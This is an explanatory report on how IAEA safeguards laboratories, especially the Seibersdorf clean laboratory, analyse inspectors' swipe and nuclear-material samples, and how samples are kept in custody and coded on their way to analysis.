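# The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories and the Seibersdorf Clean Laboratory

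## What do these laboratories analyse, and for whom?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites to check that governments use uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Some of the samples its inspectors bring back are measurable quantities of nuclear material from stocks that a state has declared. Others are cotton cloths that an inspector has wiped over a pipe or a door frame to pick up dust. The laboratories that analyse these samples form the Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL). The network includes the IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and 26 outside laboratories in member states and the European Commission. They all do this work for the IAEA's Department of Safeguards.

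### Declared material and undeclared activity

The IAEA (2015) defines safeguards as technical measures that let it independently verify a state's legal commitment not to divert nuclear material to nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). A year later, IAEA evaluator Kristine Madden put the number at 192 in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*. Nearly all of these agreements are comprehensive, meaning that the state undertakes to declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check it.

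The IAEA checks a declaration by comparing the plant's accounts with measurements. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 380. It should have 1,020 left. If inspectors measure 1,019, the IAEA has to decide whether the missing kilogram is within the error of the weighing and chemical analysis, or whether someone has taken it. The IAEA routinely does this "material balance evaluation" for every plant that handles more than one "significant quantity" of nuclear material in loose form, such as powder or gas. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough for a nuclear explosive.

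None of this helps inspectors find a workshop that the state has not declared. There is no stock list to audit, and the accounts of every declared plant may balance while the workshop runs. Inspectors have to ask whether the state's declaration is complete. That question is much more open-ended than whether the figures are right, and answering it requires different evidence.

The IAEA's yearly conclusions distinguish between declared material and all material. In its annual report for 2024, the IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 92 others, it concluded this only for *declared* material. Of those 92, 61 had brought into force an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, but the IAEA was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. The other 31 had no such protocol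 in force. The narrower conclusion means that the IAEA has checked what a state declared but cannot yet rule out undeclared material, and it is not an accusation that the state has any.

### What dust can show

Safeguards inspectors wipe surfaces because nuclear work leaves microscopic particles behind. Machining uranium metal throws off fine particles, powders escape when workers open a container, and the uranium gas used in enrichment plants turns into solid specks when it leaks into moist air. Even a well-sealed process lets out a little material. The particles settle on floors, ducts and tools, and cleaning removes most of them but rarely all. Stephan Vogt, speaking as head of the IAEA's environmental laboratory, compared this to a kitchen, where some speck survives any amount of scrubbing.

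According to the IAEA, swipe sampling began as an improvisation in Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors could not take conventional samples at a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, which was enough to work out what the plant had been doing. Inspectors now use a swipe, a specially cleaned cotton cloth about 10 by 10 centimetres.

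Todd Mock, a safeguards analyst, said in the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* that the agency can detect nuclear material weighing less than a trillionth of a gram. For comparison, a ball of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram.

Uranium occurs in ordinary rock and soil, so its presence alone is less informative than its mix of isotopes. Isotopes are variants of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and these proportions are nearly the same in ore from anywhere in the world. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium, with between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA (2025) classes uranium as highly enriched from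 20 per cent upwards, and weapon designers generally want about 90 per cent.

Suppose a plant's operator has declared that it enriches natural uranium to at most 5 per cent. Dust at 0.7 per cent is the raw material, dust at 4 per cent is the product, and dust at 0.3 per cent is the depleted residue. If a particle is at 60 per cent, either the plant has made something its operator did not declare, or the particle came from elsewhere, for instance on second-hand equipment from another country. The isotopes alone may not show which explanation is correct.

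Plutonium is simpler in one respect, because almost none occurs naturally. Reactors make it, and its mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium dust without the other products of spent fuel therefore suggests that somebody has separated the plutonium chemically, which is a step on one route to a weapon.

According to the IAEA, analysts can determine not only a particle's enrichment but also whether the material has been inside a reactor, how it was produced and how old it is. Age here means the time since the material was last purified. It would be very useful to an inspector who wants to know whether a trace dates from a closed programme that the state has acknowledged, but it is difficult to measure on something so small. In 2025 the IAEA said that its own laboratory and others in the network were still developing the technique for uranium particles.

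However good the instruments, a clean swipe shows only that one surface carried no detectable trace on the day it was sampled. Many clean swipes from well-chosen places make an undeclared programme less likely, but they cannot prove that none exists, and they provide no evidence about buildings the inspectors never enter.

### Two kinds of sample and two ways of reading a swipe

A nuclear material sample is a measurable quantity of uranium or plutonium that inspectors take from declared stock. Most of these samples provide data for the material balance. The laboratory measures how much uranium or plutonium the sample contains and its isotopic composition, and the IAEA compares the results with the operator's figures. A smaller number are used to characterise the material. The samples are already known to contain nuclear material, so the priority is to measure it precisely.

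Laboratories analyse environmental samples, usually cloth swipes, to look for traces of material or activity that a state has not declared. Nobody knows beforehand what a swipe carries, and often it carries nothing of interest. Contamination is a nuisance with a gram of declared uranium, but it can ruin a swipe, because a stray particle from a laboratory bench looks much like one from a secret plant. Swipes therefore need laboratories with filtered air and should never share a room with ordinary nuclear material samples.

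Laboratories can examine a swipe in two ways. In bulk analysis, they measure the total uranium or plutonium on the cloth and its average isotopic composition. This is the more sensitive method, according to the IAEA, and it covers everything on the cloth, including material spread too thinly to find as separate particles. But the average can hide a small amount of highly enriched material. If a swipe carries 1,000 uranium particles of equal mass, 999 of them natural and one enriched to 90 per cent, the average is 0.8 per cent uranium-235, which would not seem unusual at a plant that handles reactor fuel.

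Particle analysis avoids the problem by finding single microscopic particles and measuring the isotopes in each one, which the IAEA calls a kind of "isotopic fingerprinting". In the example above, the one particle at 90 per cent would be obvious if the laboratory found it among the other 999. Laboratories always perform particle analysis on environmental samples, and they often run bulk analysis in parallel. Separate laboratories may do the two analyses, so samples from a single swipe kit can be analysed in more than one country.

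### Who measures and who judges

The IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf are called the Safeguards Analytical Laboratory (SAL). SAL consists of the Nuclear Material Laboratory, which handles samples from declared stock, and the Environmental Sample Laboratory, originally the Clean Laboratory, which handles swipes. The IAEA and Japan also jointly run a laboratory at Rokkasho for nuclear material samples collected there.

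*The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (2024), by three IAEA staff members, Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, reported that SAL analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples but has capacity for no more than 20 per cent of the environmental ones. Laboratories run by member states do most of the remaining work. The IAEA therefore relies heavily on outside laboratories when it looks for hidden activity, which is the work that leads to accusations, but checks declared stocks largely with its own instruments.

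These laboratories report measurements and do not decide whether a state has broken its obligations. An outside laboratory would have little basis for that judgement, because the swipe arrives under a code, without the name of the country or the site, and the analyst has no declaration to compare it with. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent is normal in a fuel factory and alarming in a warehouse the state has not declared, but the laboratory's result would be the same in both cases. *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes how the laboratory's task ends with reporting its results, after which the IAEA reviews the data and uses them in its evaluation of the state.

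Inside the Department of Safeguards, analysts who specialise in environmental samples interpret the measurements. *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards*, an IAEA paper by Norman, describes the growing quantity and variety of the data as a challenge for these analysts. The findings then go to a state evaluation group, which the IAEA forms from its own staff for each country. The group considers them together with all the other information the agency has, including the state's declarations, inspectors' measurements, remote monitoring, satellite images and trade information. A swipe result is one part of this evidence and is sometimes decisive.

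The IAEA can have laboratory results for years without being able to reach a conclusion, as happened with Iran. In June 2025 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its governing board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, after gaining access in 2019 and 2020. The agency had been asking Iran to explain the particles ever since. At the end of 2024, years after the laboratories had finished their work, it still listed the particles at two of the locations as unresolved. Without an explanation, the agency held, it could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

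A formal finding of non-compliance is both a political and a technical decision, made by the 35 member states on the IAEA's Board of Governors. In June 2011 the Board voted to find Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour. When Syria let inspectors take environmental samples at three related locations in 2024, the IAEA said in advance that it would analyse the samples, assess the results, and then discuss them with Syria before reporting to the Board.

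### A different network with a similar name

ALMERA (Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity) is another IAEA network, much larger than the Network of Analytical Laboratories and with a different purpose. The IAEA set it up in 1995 so that governments would have reliable and timely measurements after an accidental or deliberate release of radioactivity. In September 2025 it had 201 laboratories in 90 countries.

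ALMERA and the safeguards network are easy to confuse because both analyse what the IAEA calls environmental samples and take part in comparison exercises. ALMERA laboratories help to establish how much radioactivity has entered the environment and where it has spread, while safeguards laboratories look for a few particles that might reveal what happened inside a building. Governments nominate their laboratories for ALMERA, but the IAEA must qualify outside laboratories for safeguards work, which Balsley and colleagues say usually takes two to five years. The figure of "200 laboratories in 90 countries" describes ALMERA, so it is not evidence that safeguards analysis has a broad international base. The safeguards network has 26 outside laboratories, not all of which analyse swipes.

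### How many samples

The IAEA collects few samples for a system that covers most of the world. In 2024 it collected 1,315: 633 environmental samples, 582 nuclear material samples for accounting, another 99 for characterising material, and one sample of heavy water, which some reactors use. The 2023 figures were similar, with 600 environmental samples and 565 of nuclear material.

The IAEA divides environmental samples before analysis. Laboratories analysed 1,240 subsamples from the 633 samples collected in 2024, an average of almost two per sample.

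Several IAEA web pages still give a figure of about 400 environmental samples a year, which is out of date, since Balsley and colleagues describe a rise from roughly 300 to 600 over a decade. The most recent figure for 2025 comes from a video the IAEA showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the video said that nearly 1,000 samples were collected in 2025, but did not break them down by type, so the number of swipes is unknown. The total could reflect a real drop from 1,315, or the video may have left out some category. The IAEA does not seem to expect demand to ease. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), its list of needs for which it seeks outside support, places more capacity for environmental samples among its 17 highest priorities.

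## What can the clean laboratory at Seibersdorf do, and why was it built?

An analyst who finds a particle of highly enriched uranium on a swipe has to be sure that it came from the inspected building and not from the laboratory. Laboratories keep such uranium because analysts check their instruments against reference materials of known composition. One of these, an American standard called U900, contains about 90 per cent uranium-235. A speck of it on a swipe from a civilian fuel factory would look like evidence of weapon-grade material.

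In a chapter of the IAEA's *Clean laboratories and clean rooms for analysis of radionuclides and trace elements* (2003), Stephan Vogt, who then worked at the clean laboratory, put the detection limit of one of its instruments at about 10 million uranium atoms. A ball of uranium oxide one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across is too small to see, but it holds about 10 billion uranium atoms, roughly a thousand times that limit.

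### How a clean room works

Engineers grade clean rooms by counting the particles in the air. "Class 100" means a cubic foot of air holds no more than 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger (about 3,500 per cubic metre). At Seibersdorf this standard applies to the benches and fume hoods where staff open samples. Vogt gave a much looser limit, class 100,000, for the corridors.

Fine filters in the ceiling remove most particles, and a smooth flow of air at about 32 metres a minute carries many of the rest off the bench before they can settle. Anything that disrupts the flow lets particles linger, so a cluttered bench is dirtier than a clear one under the same filter.

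The chemistry rooms are also at slightly higher pressure than the areas around them, so air flows out when someone opens a door. Their pressure is at most 30 pascals, or about 0.03 per cent, above the atmosphere outside. A laboratory that handles large amounts of plutonium normally keeps its pressure low instead, so that any leak draws air inwards and protects the people outside. A single room cannot do both, which is one practical reason to keep swipes and declared nuclear material in separate laboratories.

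People are a major source of dirt. Someone working normally sheds around 10 million particles a minute, roughly a hundred times as many as someone sitting still, and one application of mascara contains about three billion particles. Clean-room workers typically leave their shoes outside, cross a sticky mat and put on lint-free suits without metal buttons or zips. At Seibersdorf they also walk through an air shower, according to *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016).

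Samples can contaminate the room. Two Dutch chemists writing in the same IAEA volume as Vogt called this a basic conflict in clean-room work, because the room protects each sample from dirt but every sample brings some in. They recommended a separate, closed set of equipment for each kind of analysis. Seibersdorf has a dedicated room for assembling sampling kits and limits how much radioactive material staff may handle in the open. The limit for plutonium-239 was less than two millionths of a gram.

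Staff count particles with lasers every month, and an outside contractor recertifies the laboratory every year. In one set of measurements, the air at the bench where staff assemble kits had no detectable particles of half a micrometre or larger in the morning. After a six-hour working day, it had an average of 420 per cubic metre, well within the limit.

But a particle count does not show what the particles are made of. Even at the class-100 limit, more than 100,000 particles could pass over a bench of one square metre every minute. A single uranium oxide particle among them would contain at least a hundred times the detectable amount of uranium. Staff therefore also measure blanks, which contain no sample, to find out how much uranium comes from the air, the chemicals and the equipment. They chart some of these results over time, and a rise would point to a leak or a dirty batch of acid.

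Blanks are more likely to reveal steady contamination than an isolated accident, because a single particle may land on a real swipe and miss every blank measured that week. If the blanks are consistently clean, such an accident is unlikely, but they cannot show where a given particle came from.

### The first laboratory

The IAEA wanted to screen and measure environmental samples independently, so it began planning the laboratory in 1992, soon after swipes had proved useful in Iraq. The laboratory opened in December 1995 with help from the United States and other member states. This was in time for 1996, the year from which the agency's Board of Governors had approved swipe sampling as a regular safeguards measure.

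At first the laboratory sorted samples more than it measured them. In *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue described its work in 1997. Staff made the sampling kits, screened returning swipes with gamma rays and X-rays, and archived samples. They were also setting up a quality assurance programme for the outside laboratories. Screening shows roughly what a swipe carries without destroying it, which helps the IAEA decide what further analysis to request.

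The laboratory already had instruments for more sensitive work, but samples that needed further analysis usually went to other laboratories, and there were many of them. By June 1997 inspectors had taken swipes at about 700 points in more than 45 enrichment plants and complexes with hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. These first swipes gave the IAEA a baseline for each site to compare with later swipes.

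By 2003 the laboratory was also analysing inspection samples itself. It used one kind of mass spectrometer for bulk analysis and another for particle analysis. Mass spectrometers are instruments that sort atoms by weight.

Within a few years the building was limiting this work. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that cramped workspace and inadequate air filtration had made contamination a concern in the older facilities. This is harder to reconcile with Vogt's account of a laboratory working comfortably within its limits, but both may be right, since a bench can pass its particle count even when crowding makes cross-contamination between samples more likely. The officials GAO interviewed described potential contamination, not a known false result.

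### The upgrade and who paid for it

GAO dated the upgrade to 2007 and gave its estimated cost as $112 million. *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) dated the formal project to 2009. The project was the largest capital investment in the IAEA's history. Besides the clean laboratory, it paid for a new Nuclear Material Laboratory to replace a building from the 1970s, as well as power, water, sewers and a guarded main gate.

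The regular budget, to which all member states contribute, was to provide $32 million through 2013. By early December 2012 the United States had given another $21.0 million, and other donors had given or pledged $30.1 million. The IAEA expected a further $11.9 million and still had to find $17.3 million.

The IAEA finished the project at the end of 2015 for €77.16 million, or about $107 million at the 2011 exchange rate used in GAO's audit. Voluntary contributions from 18 member states covered €56.08 million, or 73 per cent.

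The clean laboratory came first. Austria, the Czech Republic, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain and the United States funded its extension, according to the IAEA's *A New Era For Safeguards*. The extension, completed in early 2011, was built mainly to house a large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer (LG-SIMS), which had arrived in 2010 and entered service in 2011.

A second instrument followed in May 2012, with German funding, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *IAEA Inaugurates High-Precision Spectrometer* (2012). It turns a dissolved sample into a hot, electrically charged gas and measures several isotopes at once. The IAEA wanted its precision partly to distinguish more recently made plutonium from the traces that atmospheric weapons tests left around the world.

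The IAEA has since modernised other laboratories at Seibersdorf through a separate project, ReNuAL, begun in 2014. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*, the site has eight laboratories for nuclear applications such as food, agriculture and health, and two for safeguards. ReNuAL was for the first eight, so its new buildings and budget did not increase the capacity for analysing swipes.

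### How LG-SIMS finds one particle among millions

Analysts transfer dust from the cloth to a small flat disc and put the disc in a vacuum. The instrument then fires a beam of charged atoms, or ions, at the disc. According to *Secondary Ion Mass Spectrometry (SIMS)*, a guide from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, the impact knocks atoms and molecules off the surface, a fraction of them as ions. These are the "secondary" ions in the instrument's name. A magnet bends the paths of light ions more sharply than those of heavy ones, so each mass arrives at a different place.

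The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which runs an instrument of this type in Karlsruhe, describes the two stages of the analysis in *Environmental sample analysis*. In the first, the instrument searches the disc for uranium particles, which may lie among millions of grains of ordinary dust, and roughly estimates the enrichment of each. In the second, the analyst returns to selected particles and measures all their uranium isotopes at the same time. Both stages together can take less than 24 hours.

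The size of the instrument matters because some molecules weigh almost the same as the isotopes that analysts want to count. A small instrument can separate the two only by narrowing the slits that the ions pass through, which also blocks many of the ions being measured. A larger instrument spreads the beams further apart, so its slits can be wider. Losing ions matters because a particle contains few atoms and the measurement uses them up, whereas with a gram of uranium the loss would hardly matter.

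LG-SIMS improved the clean laboratory's existing ability to measure single particles. Poths, Sangely and Siegmund (2014) reported in *Application of LG-SIMS to Uranium Particles Analysis for IAEA Safeguards* that the new instrument was better at finding rare particles, allowed analysts to measure more particles per sample, and gave more accurate results, especially for uranium-234 and uranium-236. Uranium-236 forms in reactors and hardly occurs in nature, so a particle that contains it probably includes some uranium that has been through a reactor, even if the particle's enrichment looks ordinary.

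According to the IAEA, the upgrade raised the number of particles examined per sample from 5,000 to 60,000. This is an increase in coverage, though the agency described it as a more than tenfold increase in accuracy. Suppose that one in every 20,000 uranium particles on a heavily loaded swipe is highly enriched. An analyst who examines 5,000 particles at random has about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one that is highly enriched, compared with about 95 per cent for an analyst who examines 60,000.

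This also makes a negative result more informative, because analysts who find no unusual particles among 60,000 have much better grounds for thinking that the swipe carries none.

### Why not leave it to the member states?

Supporters of the upgrade argued that the IAEA needed independent and timely analysis. Some experts GAO interviewed thought the agency had made a compelling case for the upgrade. Its buildings and equipment were outdated and deteriorating, and it expected more samples as nuclear power expanded over the following 30 years. GAO had also found in 2005 that the network was working beyond its capacity, which delayed results.

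The argument from delay is the weaker of the two, because more outside laboratories would also have reduced the delay, and the IAEA was recruiting them at the time. But without a working laboratory of its own, the IAEA would have to rely entirely on some governments' laboratories for evidence that might incriminate another government. Its own laboratory lets it measure a disputed sample itself. The IAEA also employs people there who do the same work as the outside analysts and can recognise a doubtful result.

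Even after the upgrade, outside laboratories analyse most of the IAEA's environmental samples. Limited capacity may explain this. The Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe says its LG-SIMS laboratory can analyse at most about 100 samples a year, less than a sixth of the number IAEA inspectors collected in 2024. At that rate, the IAEA would need several such instruments, and the staff to run them, to analyse every sample even once.

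The laboratory also depends on governments' money, since donors paid for nearly three-quarters of the upgrade. Their contributions gave them no obvious way to alter a result, but the agency can buy the next generation of instruments only if enough of them agree to pay again.

### Dating a particle

The clean laboratory can now screen swipes, carry out bulk analysis and measure single uranium particles, but it is still developing a way to date the particles. A recent date would rule out a government's explanation that enriched uranium came from a long-closed programme or old imported equipment.

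The method uses radioactive decay as a clock. Uranium-234 turns into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,600 years. Chemical purification removes the thorium and sets the clock to zero, after which thorium slowly builds up again. Groopman, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators*, give the age as

t = R / (S × λ)

Here R is the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 ions that the instrument counts. S corrects for the different rates at which the instrument turns thorium and uranium into ions, and λ is the decay rate of uranium-234, about 2.8 millionths per year.

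Measuring the thorium is difficult because there is so little of it. A particle with 10 billion atoms of natural uranium contains about 540,000 atoms of uranium-234, and only about 30 of these will have decayed to thorium 20 years after the uranium was purified. If the uranium is enriched to 90 per cent, it contains far more uranium-234, and about 4,500 thorium atoms will have formed in the same time. The instrument detects only some of the thorium atoms.

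With so few atoms, even faint interference matters. A lead atom joined to a sodium atom differs in mass from thorium-230 by only about 0.03 per cent, and the instrument has to separate them. In a typical measurement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the detector counts thorium for 400 seconds. Electronic noise alone produces about half a count in that time, so one or two real counts would be hard to interpret.

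*Advances in age-dating of individual uranium particles* (Szakal and colleagues, 2019) nonetheless reported successful tests of the method on real particles from materials between 15 and 60 years old. If analysts detect no thorium, they can still set a maximum age. They can also pool the counts from particles with the same isotopic composition, although a match does not prove that the particles were purified at the same time. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, has developed an alternative that chemically separates the thorium and uranium before measuring them.

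If the purification left some thorium behind, the particle will look older than it is. This error would be especially awkward for inspectors because new uranium could then seem to support a government's claim that it came from an old programme. A young age is harder to dispute, provided that the analyst has calibrated the instrument properly.

In January 2026 the IAEA listed age determination for uranium and plutonium, and the timely replacement of critical instruments, among its highest priorities for outside support. The UK government helped to pay for some replacements in the two safeguards laboratories between 2016 and 2021. But in 2025 the IAEA forecast that, from the late 2020s, replacing the safeguards department's equipment and other assets would cost more than past contributions would cover.

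The instruments also need specialists to run them. In spring 2026 the IAEA advertised a three-year post, *Large-geometry SIMS Specialist (P3)*, to analyse uranium particles and develop new methods. Applicants needed at least five years' experience with LG-SIMS, which few people have outside the small number of laboratories that own such an instrument.

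## How does a swipe get from an inspected site to a result without being lost, swapped or identified?

A particle is evidence about a site only if the swipe carrying it came from there. Between the site and the laboratory, someone could lose the swipe, exchange it for a clean one or let dust from elsewhere reach it. The IAEA guards against this with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the sample and under what seals. It also uses code numbers so that outside analysts don't learn whose dust they are examining.

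Suppose inspectors plan to take a swipe from a ventilation duct at a fuel factory whose operator has declared uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent.

### From the clean room to the duct

Staff of the clean laboratory at Seibersdorf assemble and certify the sampling kits. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) put production at about 1,000 kits a year. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* (2001), described a standard kit containing seven cotton cloths, each in its own small zip bag, along with larger bags, labels, working paper, two pairs of clean-room gloves, a form and a pen. Dixit later gave the number of cloths as six to ten. The pen is included because an inspector's own could carry contamination from a recent visit to an enrichment plant.

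Each kit leaves with an IAEA identification number already on it. The number links the cloths to the form on which the inspector records the sampling, so samples from different ducts or factories are harder to confuse.

Inspectors are a likely source of stray uranium because they travel from one nuclear site to another. They therefore take a pre-inspection check swipe, which should reveal any material they have brought with them. *Life cycle of a sample* (Wagman, 2022) lists these check swipes among the kit's contents. If the duct swipe carries a particle enriched to 60 per cent and the check swipe carries a similar one, the IAEA cannot fairly attribute the particle to the factory.

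A clean check swipe is reassuring only if the laboratory used a method that could have detected a particle on it. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan of technical work for which the agency wanted member states' help, lists a rapid way to search check samples for particles among its top priorities. The method would need to be as sensitive as secondary ion mass spectrometry, which the large instrument at Seibersdorf uses.

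At the factory, the inspectors open the sealed pack only when they reach the duct. The kit has two pairs of gloves, so two people can divide the work. One wipes the duct while the other holds the bags and fills in the form, so the hand that has touched the dust never touches the outside of a bag. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later, and the IAEA trains its inspectors to take swipes. Cooley and colleagues report that it had trained more than 90 by June 1997, a year and a half after inspectors began collecting baseline swipes. The kit pictured by Kuhn and colleagues also had a control swipe, which helps reveal contamination unrelated to the site.

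At first, inspectors took many samples, each from a single point. By 2001 they mostly took composite samples, wiping a larger area within one location. Kuhn and colleagues reported that this reduced the laboratories' work without making the method less sensitive. However, inspectors cannot tell from a composite sample of a whole duct which machine the dust came from, and they may have to return to find out.

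Hot cells need a different kit because nobody can enter these shielded rooms, so someone outside has to move the cloth with remote manipulators. The IAEA's original tool was large, needed a lot of lead for shipping and did not fit the pneumatic tubes that some plants use to move small objects. After advice from a plant operator, the agency replaced it with small cellulose wipes in plastic bottles.

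### Bags, seals and the journey

The inspectors put each used cloth back into its own bag, then put all the bags and the paperwork into a larger one. The inner bags keep the cloths from contaminating each other, and the outer bag traps any dust that has settled on the inner ones.

Cooley and colleagues wrote that all samples travel to Seibersdorf under seal. A seal should show that someone has opened a package, though it can't stop them. A state that wanted to replace a dirty swipe with a clean one would need time alone with the package to defeat the seal and copy the number. Inspectors can deny it that time by carrying the samples to the laboratory themselves. Otherwise, according to Wagman, the IAEA uses a secure shipping process.

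An ordinary swipe is easy to carry because the uranium particles on it give off too little radiation to detect, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes. Wipes from a hot cell may need a shielded container, and someone has to arrange the shipment.

Because all the cloths from the duct are packed together, losing the package would mean losing the spares too. The inspectors would have to go back, and by then the operator might have cleaned or replaced the duct. The IAEA cannot rule out such a loss, but it should notice one quickly, because its Coordination and Support Section, which manages the network, tracks each sample from collection to the reporting of results. In 2025 the IAEA said that it used performance indicators to monitor every stage of collection, transport and analysis.

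The IAEA's 2022–2023 programme described the tool for distributing samples as the work of several developers on outdated foundations. It still worked but was becoming difficult to maintain, and the agency asked governments to pay for a systems analyst to rebuild it. By mid-2025 the IAEA had upgraded its "Destructive Analysis Sample Status System", but this may not be the tool that tracks swipes, because the agency normally uses "destructive analysis" for nuclear material samples.

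### Reception and a new number

A laboratory at IAEA headquarters checks items returning from the field, including environmental samples, for radiation. The check protects staff. It also protects other samples, because a heavily contaminated cloth could spoil a clean room for weeks.

The swipe's radiation level determines where it goes next. According to the IAEA's 2011 account, samples above the radioactivity limits for shipment go to the Nuclear Material Laboratory for screening and storage, because the clean laboratory has no licence to handle them. An IAEA fact sheet omits this exception and describes the clean laboratory as receiving and screening all swipe samples. The duct swipe is far below the shipment limits, so it goes to the clean laboratory.

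When a sample arrives, the Department of Safeguards gives it a new number to serve as a code, because the kit number appears on the inspector's form and the factory's staff may have seen it during the sampling. Outside laboratories know the sample only by the new number.

Accounts differ on whether coding comes before or after screening. Dixit and the 2011 account put coding first, while Wagman and an IAEA news item mention screening first. The order affects only whether IAEA staff at Seibersdorf might briefly see where a sample came from. In every account, the swipe has its code before it leaves for another laboratory.

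The code hides the country, the facility and the place where the inspector used the cloth, but an analyst may still be able to guess the kind of facility if the dust on the cloth is distinctive enough. An analyst who finds depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium together in large amounts may suspect an enrichment plant, and one who finds plutonium with the products of spent fuel may suspect a hot cell.

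The key that connects codes to places stays inside the Department of Safeguards. The Coordination and Support Section is responsible for keeping samples anonymous when it distributes them. Others in the department must also be able to reverse the code, because its evaluators have to compare each result with what the state declared. Kuhn and colleagues described a database in which the evaluators could search results by country, type of facility or laboratory, but did not say how many people had access to it.

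Results can also accumulate outside the IAEA. According to *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*, the United States' own network of laboratories receives sample results and enters them in its database. A reader may learn little from a single coded result about where the sample came from, but a long series might allow someone to recognise a plant that inspectors sample every year.

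### What screening shows, and what the laboratory has to know

Staff first screen the samples for gamma rays, which many radioactive isotopes emit at characteristic energies. They load a changer with up to 15 samples, and a detector shielded by ten centimetres of lead measures each one for an hour.

The ratios between isotopes are more informative than the amounts. Ruthenium-106 and caesium-137 both form in reactor fuel, but ruthenium-106 has a half-life of about one year and caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so the ratio of ruthenium to caesium falls by a factor of about 700 over a decade. A swipe with plenty of both therefore suggests recent work with spent fuel.

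Staff next screen the swipe with X-ray fluorescence. A robot arm holds the sample in front of an X-ray tube, and the atoms on the cloth emit X-rays of their own, at energies that differ by element. After four or five hours, staff know roughly how much uranium is on the swipe and where, but not how enriched it is. The cloth can stay in its plastic bag throughout, so screening adds almost no risk of contamination.

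Screening is much less sensitive than the analysis that follows. The IAEA gave the detection limit for uranium as about 35 billionths of a gram per square centimetre. That equals about 7,000 uranium oxide spheres, each one micrometre across, on every square centimetre of cloth. A swipe on which screening finds nothing may still carry thousands of uranium particles, so the IAEA cannot use screening to discard samples as clean.

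Some of these findings have to go with the sample. A laboratory has to know how radioactive the cloth is, because its licence limits radioactivity and its clean rooms need protection. It also needs a rough estimate of how much uranium to expect. In bulk analysis, the analyst dissolves the sample and adds a known amount of uranium-233, which hardly occurs in nature. If the instrument then counts ten atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-233, the sample contained ten uranium-238 atoms for every uranium-233 atom added. The estimate helps the analyst choose how much uranium-233 to add, because far too much or far too little makes the ratio lopsided and difficult to measure accurately.

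The laboratory must also know which analysis the IAEA wants. Kuhn and Fischer write in *Environmental Sampling Information* that the agency's database can produce letters with these instructions. The analyst does not need the name of a country for any of this, but the instructions can still reveal something about the site. For example, a request to look for plutonium in a slightly radioactive sample narrows down the kind of site, even if it does not identify the country.

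### Choosing the laboratories

Balsley and colleagues reported that Seibersdorf has capacity for no more than a fifth of the environmental samples, so the duct swipe will probably leave Austria. The Coordination and Support Section chooses its destination based partly on which laboratories have room and partly on the method needed, because the IAEA qualifies each laboratory for particular kinds of analysis.

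In 2022, nine outside laboratories could do particle analysis for the IAEA and ten could do bulk analysis. Three organisations, in France, Japan and South Korea, could do both, so there were 16 in all. Wagman gave the same total that year.

The IAEA needs outside laboratories for some measurements even when its own staff have time. In 2022, it relied on network laboratories that use fission tracks to locate single particles and measure their plutonium isotopes. Analysts spread the dust on plastic film and put it in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the film around any particle that contains plutonium or uranium-235, so an analyst can find the particle under a microscope and move it to a mass spectrometer. Seibersdorf was still developing an alternative that vaporises particles with a laser.

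For the duct swipe, the IAEA wants to know whether any particle exceeds the declared 5 per cent, so it will ask for particle analysis. It may also ask for bulk analysis, which requires another cloth from the kit because the analyst burns the cotton at 600 degrees Celsius and dissolves the ash.

### One laboratory or two?

In 2013 GAO reported that the IAEA typically relied on two network laboratories to analyze a given sample, so that consistent results would confirm their accuracy. In practice, some important measurements may not be independently repeated.

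Neither Wagman's account nor the IAEA's 2022–2023 programme mentions a rule of two laboratories. The best recent evidence, which is indirect, is that in 2024 laboratories analysed an average of almost two subsamples for each environmental sample collected. That is consistent with GAO's description, but equally consistent with one laboratory doing the particle analysis and another the bulk analysis. The programme said that environmental samples generally undergo both.

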